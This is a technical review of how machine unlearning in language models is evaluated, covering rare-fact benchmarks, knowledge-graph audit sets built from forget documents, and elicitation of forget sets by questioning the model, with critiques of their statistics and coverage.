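Developers usually score web pages for quality before training and discard those that score badly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rare facts in the discarded pages by searching for pairs that disagreed about the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. They used these pairs to build ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers.

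A model achieves complete recall on a question if it gives all the documented answers and no wrong ones. On average, the models tested achieved complete recall on 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 22.7% about news and public information, 12.0% about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% about consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers often train models on Wikipedia repeatedly, and it covers prominent people and events better than product prices or vote counts.

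The drop from 38.7% to 6.2% is easy to overinterpret. Models gave some but not all of the documented answers, with no wrong ones, on another 62.1% of consumer products questions and 55.6% of civic affairs questions. They therefore produced at least one documented answer about 68% of the time in both fields. Their main failure was omitting the second answer. The fields may also differ in how lopsided the disagreements are, which matters because models were more likely to give both answers when more web pages supported the less common one.

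Pan and colleagues did not entirely avoid well-documented facts either. They kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, independent of the original pages, supported each answer. This is a sensible protection against errors, but it removes any fact that appears in only one document. Badhe and colleagues describe evidence from more specialised fields, including a medical study in which openly available models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the patient's signs and symptoms. That task tests diagnosis as well as memory, so it does not measure missing facts alone.

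ElephantBench exposes a problem in testing unlearning. Suppose the forget set gives Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August, and after unlearning the model says 27 August. A test with one accepted answer would count this as forgetting, although the model may have switched to the other date it had learned. Popular facts can have conflicting versions too, but a tester is more likely to know about them.

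### Are rare facts easier to unlearn?

If a model stores a rare fact less firmly, unlearning might remove it more easily. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by controlling how often a model saw each fact. They invented 10,000 people and gave each a short biography with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained four small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies, with one group of biographies appearing ten times as often as the rest.

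Krishnan and colleagues also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people. By the end of training, the models could answer about 80% of the questions about the other half, even though those questions were not in the training data. The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to some of these questions, from either the frequent group or an infrequent one. They tested the result by asking the questions again and by giving the models the start of a biography to complete. The questions measure recall and the biographies measure what the model has stored, which is close to the distinction that Calderon and colleagues draw.

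Frequency made little difference to the question scores. When the smallest model unlearned people's employers by gradient ascent, its score on questions fell below 20% for both groups. But it still completed the biographies of the frequent group about 20 points better than those of the less frequent group. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten both groups equally. Larger models showed a wider gap between question and biography scores, so they lost the ability to answer while keeping more of the underlying text.

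Krishnan and colleagues also trained the models to reply "I don't know". Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, so the models had learned a new reply to questions but kept almost all of what they knew.

They repeated the comparison on real facts with OLMo-7B. Its training data is public, so they could count how often a subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They used three sets of questions, on capital cities, who wrote which books, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia. For the same loss of general ability, OLMo-7B forgot the infrequent facts more thoroughly than the frequent ones. In some runs it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, but when asked whether the correct answer was true or false, it still did at least 99% as well as before.

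These results are the best evidence that rarer facts are easier to unlearn, but the "infrequent" facts are not very rare. The median number of joint appearances was 4,897 for the capitals, 226 for the Wikipedia questions and 124 for the books. Kandpal and colleagues found that ordinary trivia questions often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. The two counts use different methods and texts, but they suggest that Krishnan and colleagues' infrequent facts are common enough to appear in ordinary trivia questions. Examples include the capital of Aruba and the author of *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*.

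A few counts are plainly too low. Shakespeare's authorship of *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* is classed as infrequent, with only 128 joint appearances, presumably because few people write out the full title. The invented biographies weren't rare in the relevant sense either, because the models went through their training data 100 times. They saw even an infrequent biography at least 100 times, with no other text to compete with it.

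### Testing the UNLamb result

Borisiuk and colleagues used the UNLamb benchmark for their experiments on rarely viewed facts. It comes from PopQA, a set of questions that Mallen and colleagues made from Wikidata triples in 2023. Each PopQA question has a popularity score based on views of its subject's Wikipedia page. Borisiuk and colleagues ranked 11,600 of these facts by that score. In the main comparison, a model unlearns either the bottom 10% (the rare facts) or the top 10% (the popular ones) and should retain the middle 80%.

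The table gives the ROUGE-L scores for two models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. "Kept" is the score on the middle 80%.

| Model and method | Rare facts | Kept | Popular facts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
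| RMU | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

On Gemma, gradient ascent cut the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25 and the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Borisiuk and colleagues take this as support for their view that rare facts are easier to forget. But the run on rare facts also cut the score on the facts to be kept by a fifth, while the run on popular facts didn't change that score and had very little effect on the model overall. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the popular facts under a stronger setting that lowered the score on the facts to be kept by the same amount.

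On Llama, the order is reversed for two of the four methods, gradient ascent and NPO. Both removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but removing popular facts also did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues are referring to this damage when they call rare facts easier to remove cleanly. To judge that claim, a tester needs to compare runs that do equal damage.

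One of their additional experiments comes close to comparing popular and rare facts at equal collateral damage. They varied $\lambda$, the weight that gradient difference gives to preserving the retain set. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the score on the facts to be kept ended at 0.94 in both runs, while the score on the facts to be forgotten fell from 1.00 to 0.68 for popular facts and from 0.97 to 0.77 for rare ones. Llama had therefore forgotten somewhat more of the popular facts. One setting with one random seed is too little to conclude that popular facts are easier to unlearn, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that rare facts are easier.

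### What "rare" means in UNLamb

A bigger problem with using UNLamb to study rare facts from pretraining is that the models knew hardly any of the ones it tests. The original Llama 8B scored 0.051 on the least popular 15% of UNLamb's facts and 0.536 on the most popular 15%. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on all 11,600 questions and answers before unlearning. After five passes through the data, Llama scored 0.97 on the rare facts and 1.00 on the popular ones. Almost all of the rare-fact score and nearly half of the popular-fact score came from this fine-tuning.

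Fine-tuned facts seem to be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared celebrities whom Llama2-7B knew from pretraining with invented people added by fine-tuning, and found the added knowledge more vulnerable to unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found the same in models that handle images as well as text, which lost knowledge of fictitious landmarks and synthetic faces much faster than knowledge of real ones. The paper suggests that many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, which is a fairly direct way to undo recent fine-tuning.

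Fine-tuning contributes more to a model's knowledge of UNLamb's rare facts than to its knowledge of the popular ones. This could make the rare facts easier to unlearn even if rarity itself had no effect, and the Gemma result can't distinguish the effect of fine-tuning from that of rarity.

Before fine-tuning, however, Llama may have stored more of the rare facts than its score of 0.051 suggests, because the score comes from direct questions, which can miss a stored rare fact. Fine-tuning may have taught Llama some of these facts and made others easier to recall. Running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test before fine-tuning would show roughly how many facts belonged to each group. In a model this small, many were probably missing altogether.

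Gemma's score of 0.46 on the rare facts after fine-tuning is also ambiguous. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long-tail facts remain hard to learn even with substantial fine-tuning, which would explain why Gemma learned so few of them. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on unpopular facts can teach a model to guess a plausible answer from the relation. Such a model might answer "politician" whenever it is asked for an obscure person's occupation, and it would often be right. If unlearning then disrupts this habit, the score falls even though the model has not lost any facts about individual people.

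Page views are also a doubtful measure of rarity. They track what Llama knew on average, as the gap between 0.051 and 0.536 shows. But they measure interest in the subject, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the subject's frequency stops predicting accuracy among the rarest facts. Borisiuk and colleagues use hassium's atomic number as an example of a rare fact. Few people may read the article on hassium, but every complete periodic table lists its atomic number.

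### What this implies for specialised facts

UNLamb provides useful evidence about removing recently taught facts on obscure Wikipedia subjects, but little about removing a specialised fact that a model learned in pretraining from a few technical documents. Krishnan and colleagues' work on OLMo-7B is more relevant because the model learned the facts in pretraining and their appearances were counted in the training data. Their results give some reason to expect that rarer facts are easier to remove, but extending the trend from 124 appearances down to three or four is a guess.

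A low score on a rare subject may also be weak evidence of forgetting. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models after unlearning with questions that described a person or thing indirectly. For popular subjects, the models named the supposedly forgotten subject in their reasoning more than 74% of the time. For niche subjects they never did, yet they still answered 60–90% of the indirect questions correctly. A tester who only searched the replies for the forbidden name would have passed the model on these subjects. Some of the correct answers may have come from inference, but the niche subjects were not as thoroughly forgotten as the missing names suggested.

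*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows that less prominent facts can be tested without teaching them to the model first. Its forget set has 100 questions on niche historical topics, its retain set has another 500 questions, and the paper checks that the model learned these facts in pretraining. The answers are names, dates and places that are hard to guess. The test uses several wordings of each question and counts the worst result, so a model fails if it reveals the answer even once. This is stricter than UNLamb's single question, though it still requires a model that can state the fact when asked.

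That requirement excludes many of the facts that matter most here. If a small model can answer only about one in twenty questions on obscure subjects, a test limited to the questions it can answer will mostly cover the easiest ones. To extend Krishnan and colleagues' method, a tester could pick facts from technical documents in OLMo's public training data, count how often each appears, and use passages from those documents to check what the model has stored. Comparing facts that appear three, thirty and three hundred times, when unlearning does equal damage to the rest of the model, would show whether the trend continues among rare facts.

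## Building a domain knowledge graph from documents

Testing a model on facts from specialist documents requires a list of those facts. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduces HANKER, a system that produces this list automatically by turning the documents into a knowledge graph. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), published at the AAAI conference, renames the system LUCID. The paper reports the same main results and adds an analysis of how much of its own source material MUSE covers.

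LUCID builds one graph from the forget set, $G_f$, and another from the retain set, $G_r$. It then removes every triple in the first graph that also appears in the second:

$$G_{\text{test}} = G_f \setminus G_r$$

A language model writes several questions about each remaining triple.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a model to unlearn the service manual for a fictional pump, the Corvane 40. The manual contains three sentences: "The Corvane 40 is a centrifugal pump from Hestrel. Its shaft seal is nitrile rubber, which swells in toluene. If the casing has exceeded 80 °C, replace the shaft seal before restarting the pump." The retain set includes Hestrel's sales catalogue and a chemistry textbook.

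| Triple from the manual | Also appears in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Corvane 40, type, centrifugal pump) | Sales catalogue | Struck out |
| (Corvane 40, manufacturer, Hestrel) | Sales catalogue | Struck out |
| (nitrile rubber, swells in, toluene) | Chemistry textbook | Struck out |
| (Corvane 40, shaft seal material, nitrile rubber) | Nothing else | "What material is the Corvane 40's shaft seal?" |
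| (Corvane 40, replace before restart, shaft seal) | Nothing else | "Above what casing temperature must an engineer replace the Corvane 40's shaft seal before restarting it?" |

If the catalogue lists the pump as "C40" and the textbook lists the rubber as "NBR", a program will find no matches until someone merges the names. The last triple omits the temperature, but a question writer who also sees the original sentence can still ask about it. The tester should keep the struck-out triples because the facts about toluene and the seal together imply that the pump shouldn't handle toluene, which matters when testing what a model can infer.

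### Setting the boundary of the domain

When an unlearning request names particular documents, any fact in them can be tested, but when it names a subject, testers must judge which facts belong to it. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) built a graph of diabetes knowledge from 350,000 medical paper abstracts. A language model was asked to pick out the entities in each abstract that were relevant to diabetes and its accompanying conditions. Changing an example in the instruction significantly changed how many entities the model found. Two testers with the same documents could therefore report different coverage just by wording the instruction differently.

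The model must also have had a chance to learn the documents. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' false answers by their cause. It tests what models do when they lack the knowledge to answer, using private data, invented entities, and news and paper abstracts from March to November 2025, after the training data of most of its models ended. Tests of unlearning pretrained knowledge should avoid this kind of material.

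A fact's rarity is a less reliable sign that a model hasn't learned it. Wu and colleagues also collected obscure entries from Wikipedia and the Chinese encyclopaedia Baidu Baike, which they describe as outside the models' memory. But Calderon and colleagues found that very large models can store most rare Wikipedia facts. Testing the model on a few dozen questions from a field is worthwhile before building a graph of the whole field.

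### Documents or a ready-made vocabulary

Some fields already have expert-curated graphs. In medicine, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many vocabularies and connects their concepts with relations such as "treats" and "causes". Synonyms share one identifier, so "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" refer to the same entity.

*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) uses a graph based on UMLS to generate 24,000 questions for training a model in medical reasoning. A program picks a starting concept, follows relations at random and gives the resulting path to a language model, which writes a question that depends on every step. One path goes from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia. The program favours starting concepts it has used less often, to stop the questions clustering around a few well-connected concepts. A test of rare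 facts could use the same rule.

A tester who starts from UMLS avoids most extraction errors and gets synonyms as well. But its triples aren't linked to the documents in a removal request. Many are textbook facts, such as that aspirin may treat a heart attack, which an unlearning method should preserve when it removes one drug company's internal reports.

UMLS also lacks many of the terms specialists use. Belova and colleagues could link only about 48% of the 117,317 entities they had found in the diabetes abstracts to any of 3.6 million UMLS entries. Some of the rest are probably extraction errors or wordings the search missed, so the true gap is likely to be smaller than 52%. Even so, a test limited to UMLS would probably miss much of what is in research papers. A sensible compromise is to take the facts from the documents and use UMLS to standardise the entity names.

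None of these projects tests unlearning with a medical, legal or technical graph. LUCID's documents are news articles and novels, and the two UMLS projects don't test unlearning. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) test medical unlearning in *From Learning to Unlearning*, but without a graph. They added invented patient details to questions about medical scans, and false or outdated advice to questions about skin conditions. They then fine-tuned a model on this material and tried to make the model forget it, which seems to be easier than removing what a model learned in pretraining.

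### Extracting the triples

LUCID first splits the text into passages and works out which entity each pronoun refers to. REBEL, a model trained to extract entities and relations, then produces the triples. It extracted 24,763 triples from MUSE's news articles and 41,123 from the Harry Potter books.

The relations can fit the source text poorly. In an example that Jiang and colleagues give to their question writer, a passage about how the Greek Orthodox Church observes Lent becomes (Lent, religion, Greek Orthodox). The triple keeps the connection but omits the start date, length and dietary rules.

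A general language model can also extract triples without special training. Belova and colleagues compared this approach with GraphMERT, their own 80-million-parameter model, which they trained on the diabetes abstracts and 28,533 triples from UMLS. GraphMERT predicts the missing object of a triple as a set of likely tokens, and a larger model assembles these into a phrase. For the comparison, they gave the same abstracts to Qwen3-32B, a model 400 times as large, and kept only the triples that used the same 28 relations.

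Qwen3-32B then judged whether the source passage supported each triple. It accepted 69.8% of GraphMERT's triples but only 40.2% of its own. One of its own incorrect triples was (diabetes, has finding site, urban area), where "site" should mean a part of the body. Another connected diabetes with mammography because both appeared in the same abstract.

In a second round, the judge could also accept triples that were generally true even if the passage didn't support them. Among well-formed triples, this raised the acceptance rate from 76.9% to 80.2% for GraphMERT and from 55.6% to 71.9% for Qwen3-32B. Belova and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B relied heavily on its background knowledge when it built the graph. Roughly one in six of its well-formed triples seem to have been true but not supported by the text.

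Such triples would distort a test of unlearning. An unlearning method isn't meant to remove a fact that was never in the forget set. The fact is also likely to be common knowledge, so the model will still answer questions about it correctly and the tester will record a failure. Prompting a model can be a useful way to list facts, but a tester should do it separately and label the results.

The problem may be smaller with better models. Belova and colleagues also extracted triples with Grok 4 Fast, which is far larger than Qwen3-32B. The judge found support in the passage for 79.4% of these, a higher share than for GraphMERT's, and accepting general truths raised the figure only to 79.7%. The results also depend on the judge. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the more lenient instruction lowered the acceptance rate for Qwen3-32B's full set of triples from 49.1% to 44.3%, because Gemini more often failed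 to reach a verdict.

These results justify checking every triple against its source passage, but not the researchers' advice to avoid graphs from language models in fields such as medicine and law. GraphMERT isn't a practical alternative for most removal requests, since it needs about 100 million tokens of text and an existing graph to learn from.

### Merging names and checking a sample

LUCID resolves pronouns but does not link entities to a vocabulary, so if two articles use different names for the same company, the graph may treat them as two companies. After LUCID removed shared facts, its news graph had 20,079 entities and 16,912 links, so it must consist of at least 3,167 separate pieces. This is partly because news articles cover unrelated subjects, but unmerged names would also break up the graph.

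Missed merges can leave shared facts in the test because the program fails to match their triples. Merging too much can remove facts that appear only in the forget set. This could happen if a program always treated "MI" as "myocardial infarction", because "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a heart valve problem.

The next step is to compare a sample of the triples with the text. Jiang and colleagues did this for 100 random passages from each of MUSE's two collections. They judged 76% of the news triples and 61% of the Harry Potter triples accurate. With about two triples per passage, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so extraction was clearly less reliable for fiction. There is no comparable figure for manuals or legal contracts.

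The answers to the questions were better, matching the text 91% of the time for news and 84% for the books. But a 16% error rate still means that almost 18,000 of the 111,855 book questions have the wrong reference answer. If a model answers one of these correctly, the test will usually count the fact as forgotten.

This check finds errors in the triples the program extracted, but not facts it missed. To find those, a tester could read a few dozen passages and write down every fact in them before looking at the program's list. The share of these facts that also appear in the graph would roughly estimate how complete the graph is.

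Checking triples with a language model is cheaper but risky. When Belova and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check whether triples used their relations correctly, it accepted 68.7% of GraphMERT's triples but only 53.4% of those from UMLS. Experts had curated the UMLS triples, so the result casts doubt on the model's judgments.

### Removing shared facts

LUCID treats a fact as shared if the same two entities and the same relation appear in both graphs. By this standard, the retain set contained 31.7% of the news facts and 33.7% of the book facts. Removing them left 16,912 news facts and 27,254 book facts.

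Exact matching misses shared facts that the two sets express differently, which makes the estimate of overlap too low. It can also match triples that mean different things in context, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The size of these errors is unknown because the hand check didn't cover the matches.

The shared facts had a large effect on the scores. Jiang and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on the news articles with 126,224 questions about all the facts, and again with the 69,609 questions left after removing the shared facts. They counted an answer as remembered if it contained every word of the reference answer. Removing the shared facts reduced the number of questions by 45%, but the number of remembered answers by 71–73%.

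The models therefore gave a full answer to 17–24% of the questions about shared facts and only 5–7% of the others. One would expect this if the models learned the shared facts from both sets and kept seeing some of them in the retain set during unlearning. The shared facts also had about seven questions each, compared with four for the rest, presumably because they appeared in more passages, so removing them probably leaves a test with a larger share of rarely mentioned facts.

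Redundancy inflated ROUGE scores by 19.7% to 26.1% in relative terms across the four methods. The abstract's wording, "from 19.7% to 26.1%", can be misread as a rise from one score to another. For example, including the shared facts raised one method's score from 0.22 to 0.28. A higher score after unlearning means that the model still knows more, so shared facts make unlearning look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues mistakenly say the opposite, that the inflated scores may lead testers to overestimate how well unlearning works.

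### Should a shared fact be forgotten?

Better software for matching triples would not settle which facts a model should forget. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual standard, a reference model that would learn any fact in the retain set. A well-unlearned model should therefore know those facts too.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a New York Times article about a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Tokyo on a Monday. The newspaper wants the article removed, but the training data still includes a Wikipedia article about a strong tremor in the Japanese capital at the start of the week. The first version of their paper claims that both descriptions give the location, magnitude and timing, but "strong" is not a magnitude. With a separate triple for each fact, it is clear that the place and approximate time are public and should stay, while the figure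 of 6.2 appears only in the newspaper and should be removed. LUCID's exact matching would miss the overlap in location unless someone had merged "Tokyo" with "the Japanese capital".

To measure how well methods make this distinction, Jeung and colleagues invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear in no other. They trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then tried to make it unlearn one of them. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four of the nine methods they tested.

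| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Reference model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

None of the nine methods came close to the reference model. Giving more weight to the retain set in gradient difference preserved more of the shared facts, but only up to a point, and the model also kept more of what it should have unlearned.

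If a tester asked about all 72 professors in the forgotten document without separating out the shared facts, the reference model would score 82.8 and gradient ascent 46.3. All nine methods would appear to have forgotten more than the reference model, so a tester looking for the lowest score would prefer any of them to this ideal result.

The overlap in this experiment is extreme. Five sixths of the professors in the forgotten document also appear in all four others, whereas LUCID found exact matches for only about a third of MUSE's facts. A specialised fact might appear in just one other document, and DUSK doesn't show how well methods preserve a fact with so little support.

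The standard Jeung and colleagues use makes sense for the copyright claims they have in mind, which usually concern specific documents rather than individual facts. They also check separately whether the model can reproduce a document's wording, which it should no longer be able to do even if it retains the facts.

The same standard can fail for private or hazardous information. If someone's home address appears in both the forget set and a retained document, the person still wants the model to forget it. LUCID would delete the question about the address, so the test would not show whether the model still knows it. Here the shared triples are more useful for finding retained documents that belong in the forget set. A tester therefore needs to know whether a request concerns a document or a fact before deleting any questions.

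Even for a copyright claim, the available retain set only approximates the one in the definition, which is everything else the model learned from. For a pretrained model, this may be trillions of tokens, too many to turn into a graph. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model outputs 1472 as the year Orkney became part of Scotland, both before and after unlearning. The date appears in many histories of Scotland, so the answer is weak evidence that the model retains what it learned from a particular news article.

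### Turning triples into questions

For each remaining triple, LUCID gives the language model DeepSeek-V3 the triple and its source passage. It prompts the model to write up to five questions that are answerable from the passage alone and have only one correct answer. The questions may be about the object of the triple, the relation between the two entities, or details in the passage that establish the relation. This produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books, or just over four per triple.

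Including the passage recovers some of the information the triples leave out. One example question in the instructions is how long Lent lasts in the Greek Orthodox tradition. The answer, 40 days, is in the passage but not in the triple. However, LUCID compares only the triples with the retain set, so a detail like this can enter the test even if the retain set contains it. It would be safer to turn each finished question and answer back into a triple and check that against the retain set too. A passage that yields no triples gets no questions, however many procedures it describes.

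A model could also answer the Lent questions without having seen the passage, which makes them a weaker test. Unlike MUSE's instructions, LUCID's do not exclude such questions. Jiang and colleagues rated 99% of the questions as clear, but a clear question can still be a poor test of whether a model remembers a particular document.

### What the larger test found

To estimate MUSE's coverage, Jiang and colleagues counted a triple as covered if MUSE's questions mentioned both of its entities. This is generous, since a question might mention two people without asking about their relation. With shared facts removed, MUSE still covered only 0.60% of the news triples and 1.74% of the book triples. These totals exclude facts the extractor missed, so coverage of everything in the texts may be even lower.

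LUCID tests the model on every triple in its graph. A tester with less computing power could use the graph to draw a random sample of triples instead, whereas MUSE's questions are not a random sample.

Before unlearning, Jiang and colleagues' test, LUCID, found 4,688 remembered answers on the news articles and MUSE found 33, which they emphasise as a 142-fold increase in detection power. But LUCID has almost 700 times as many questions, so comparing the raw counts is misleading. The table converts the counts to percentages, assuming that MUSE has 100 questions for each collection.

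| Method | News, MUSE | News, LUCID | Books, MUSE | Books, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33% | 6.7% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 18% | 5.3% | 6% | 3.1% |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 19% | 5.4% | 4% | 3.1% |
| NPO with retain training | 27% | 6.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Task vector | 33% | 7.0% | 25% | 4.2% |

The retain penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on the retain set, while retain training continues ordinary training on that set. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

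The low percentages for LUCID don't mean that unlearning succeeded. Before unlearning, the model fully answered only 6.7% of the news questions, so the test could detect the loss of only a small part of the graph. The other facts may be ones the model never learned, couldn't recall or expressed in different words.

It is fairer to compare the share of the original score that each method removed. On the news articles, gradient ascent with a retain penalty cut the MUSE score by 45% but the LUCID score by only 21%. On the books, it cut them by 76% and 26%. After NPO with retain training, the model gave no remembered answers to MUSE's book questions but 1,435 to LUCID's. MUSE's small set of questions may therefore have made these methods look more effective than they are.

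The difference could also come from questions a model can answer without the forget set. If a reference model scored about 3.6% on LUCID's news questions and zero on MUSE's, gradient ascent would have removed the same share of the remaining knowledge on both tests. Jiang and colleagues don't report a reference model's score, although it would be easy to run their questions on one.

A second measure uses another model to decide whether a reply and the reference answer agree in meaning. By this measure, unlearning appeared to fail almost completely on the news questions, where 34% of replies passed before unlearning and 31–34% passed after it. However, the measure gave a strange result on MUSE's book questions. When NPO with retain training cut the number of full answers from 25 to zero, the number that passed the meaning test rose from 15 to 34. The word-matching scores are safer evidence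 until someone compares a sample of the model's verdicts with human judgements.

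## Listing the facts by questioning the model

Building a graph from documents requires access to them, and the graph lists what a model could have learned rather than what it did learn. Someone who wants a company to remove personal information from its model usually can't see the training data or tell which details the model picked up. The alternative is elicitation, which means questioning the model before unlearning and building the forget set or the test from its answers. Elicitation can start from just a name and find facts that no encyclopaedia contains.

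Questioning the model also relies on its answers to show which facts it has stored. Models fabricate some answers and often fail to output rare facts that they have stored.

### From a name to a list

*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for any entity the model can talk about by questioning the model. The process starts with a seed entity, such as Stephen King, and a prompt for questions about ten aspects of it, including its links to other entities, controversies and lesser-known facts. A language model converts the answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). The process then repeats for each new entity, so asking about *The Shining* leads to its protagonist, Jack Torrance.

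The target model also rates each triple's relevance to the seed from 0 to 10, which filters out generic entities such as "books", and judges whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", refer to the same person.

This search could go on indefinitely, so Shah and colleagues expand fewer entities at each level. If the first level has $b$ entities and each later level has $\alpha$ times as many as the one before, the total after $d$ levels is

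$$N = b\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the reported averages for the famous people in RWKU are 57.6, 103.7 and 140.5 entities after one, two and three levels. These figures fit the formula exactly, and under that formula the total can't exceed 288 at any search depth. The size of the graph therefore depends on the settings and the first round of answers, and doesn't show that the model has run out of facts.

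In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a check for invented facts. They prompt the target model five times for everything it remembers about a name. GPT-4o splits the replies into triples and picks out objects that probably have further details, such as a book with a publication year. The target model then supplies the detail or replies "unknown". Finally, GPT-4o turns the triples into questions, and the target model answers each one five times.

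A smaller model estimates the probability $c(a, a_j)$ that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the original answer $a$. The item stays on the list if

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} c(a, a_j) < 0.7$$

This rule is lenient. If the smaller model gives every verdict with full confidence, an item is kept even when three of the five new answers contradict it. The rule also tests consistency rather than truth, so a false claim passes if the model always repeats it. Kim and colleagues keep such claims on purpose, because the model would still output them to a user.

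Two other systems produce forget sets rather than tests. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGE, which builds a graph of the entities that keep appearing alongside the target in a model's output. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiForget, which can start from a whole field, such as biosecurity, or from single statements.

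| System | First questions | Expansion | Check | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Ten aspects of the seed | Questions about each new entity | The original model must answer the finished question correctly | A limit on depth, entities or model calls |
| Kim and colleagues | "Recall everything", five times | One follow-up for each suitable triple | Five new answers must be reasonably consistent | No follow-ups left |
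| MAGE | Ten answers about the target | Questions about the target together with each new entity | An entity must appear in at least two or three of ten answers | Two or three steps from the target |
| BiForget, for a field | A list of concepts or characters | Several kinds of prompt for each one | The text must be on topic | New text adds almost no variety |

BiForget also has a second stage, which tries to draw out material that ordinary prompts miss.

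### Failures that direct questions miss

Shah and colleagues use their graph to write questions that use one, two or three links. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" uses one, "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" uses two, and asking whom that author married uses three. They sample 100 questions of each kind and say they keep only those the original model answers correctly. But the original model scored 84.1% on the three-link questions, so they can't have applied this rule strictly.

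In tests of 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B with the people in RWKU, the unlearned models still answered an average of 20.1% of one-link questions, 27.0% of two-link questions and 33.9% of three-link questions. Two other models showed the same pattern. Using a different name for the entity in the middle of a two-link question raised the score by another 2.4 points. Prompting the models to work through the links step by step made almost no difference.

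Shah and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the network's middle layers. In the Stephen King example, the original model identified the author in those layers when the question was direct, but only in later layers when the question required two links. They offer this single case as intuition rather than proof. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate Jack Torrance directly with Stephen King, so that two links in the graph are only one in the model. In either case, an indirect question could still elicit the answer after unlearning.

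After unlearning with the same 12 methods, models scored an average of 38.3 on RWKU's own forget probes and 27.0 on the elicited questions, so there is no sign that the new test finds more surviving knowledge overall. The scales differ because RWKU gives credit for partly correct answers, but RWKU clearly doesn't miss most of the failures. The two tests also rank the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). The longer questions are mainly useful for showing how the knowledge gets out.

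The contrast was larger on the Harry Potter books from MUSE. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on MUSE's measures of remaining knowledge but answered 26.4% of the three-link questions. This result is hard to interpret because the model also scored zero on MUSE's measure of the knowledge it was meant to keep, yet answered 84.3% of Shah and colleagues' questions about common relations. Shah and colleagues consider their method poorly suited to MUSE, where the forget and retain sets overlap, and they had to take the starting entities from MUSE's own questions.

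### How much of a benchmark elicitation recovers

Shah and colleagues measured coverage by checking how many existing benchmark questions their graph could reproduce. The graph matched 10,256 of RWKU's 13,131 probes (78.1%) and 2,636 of TOFU's 4,000 questions (65.9%).

Both coverage figures are generous. If a TOFU question asks which books an author wrote, finding one of them counts as covering the question. RWKU's adversarial probes may repeat the same facts, so covering 78.1% of probes doesn't necessarily mean covering 78.1% of facts. A model can also produce many facts about RWKU's celebrities, so TOFU's invented authors are a better test of how much questioning can find. Coverage on TOFU was 12 points lower.

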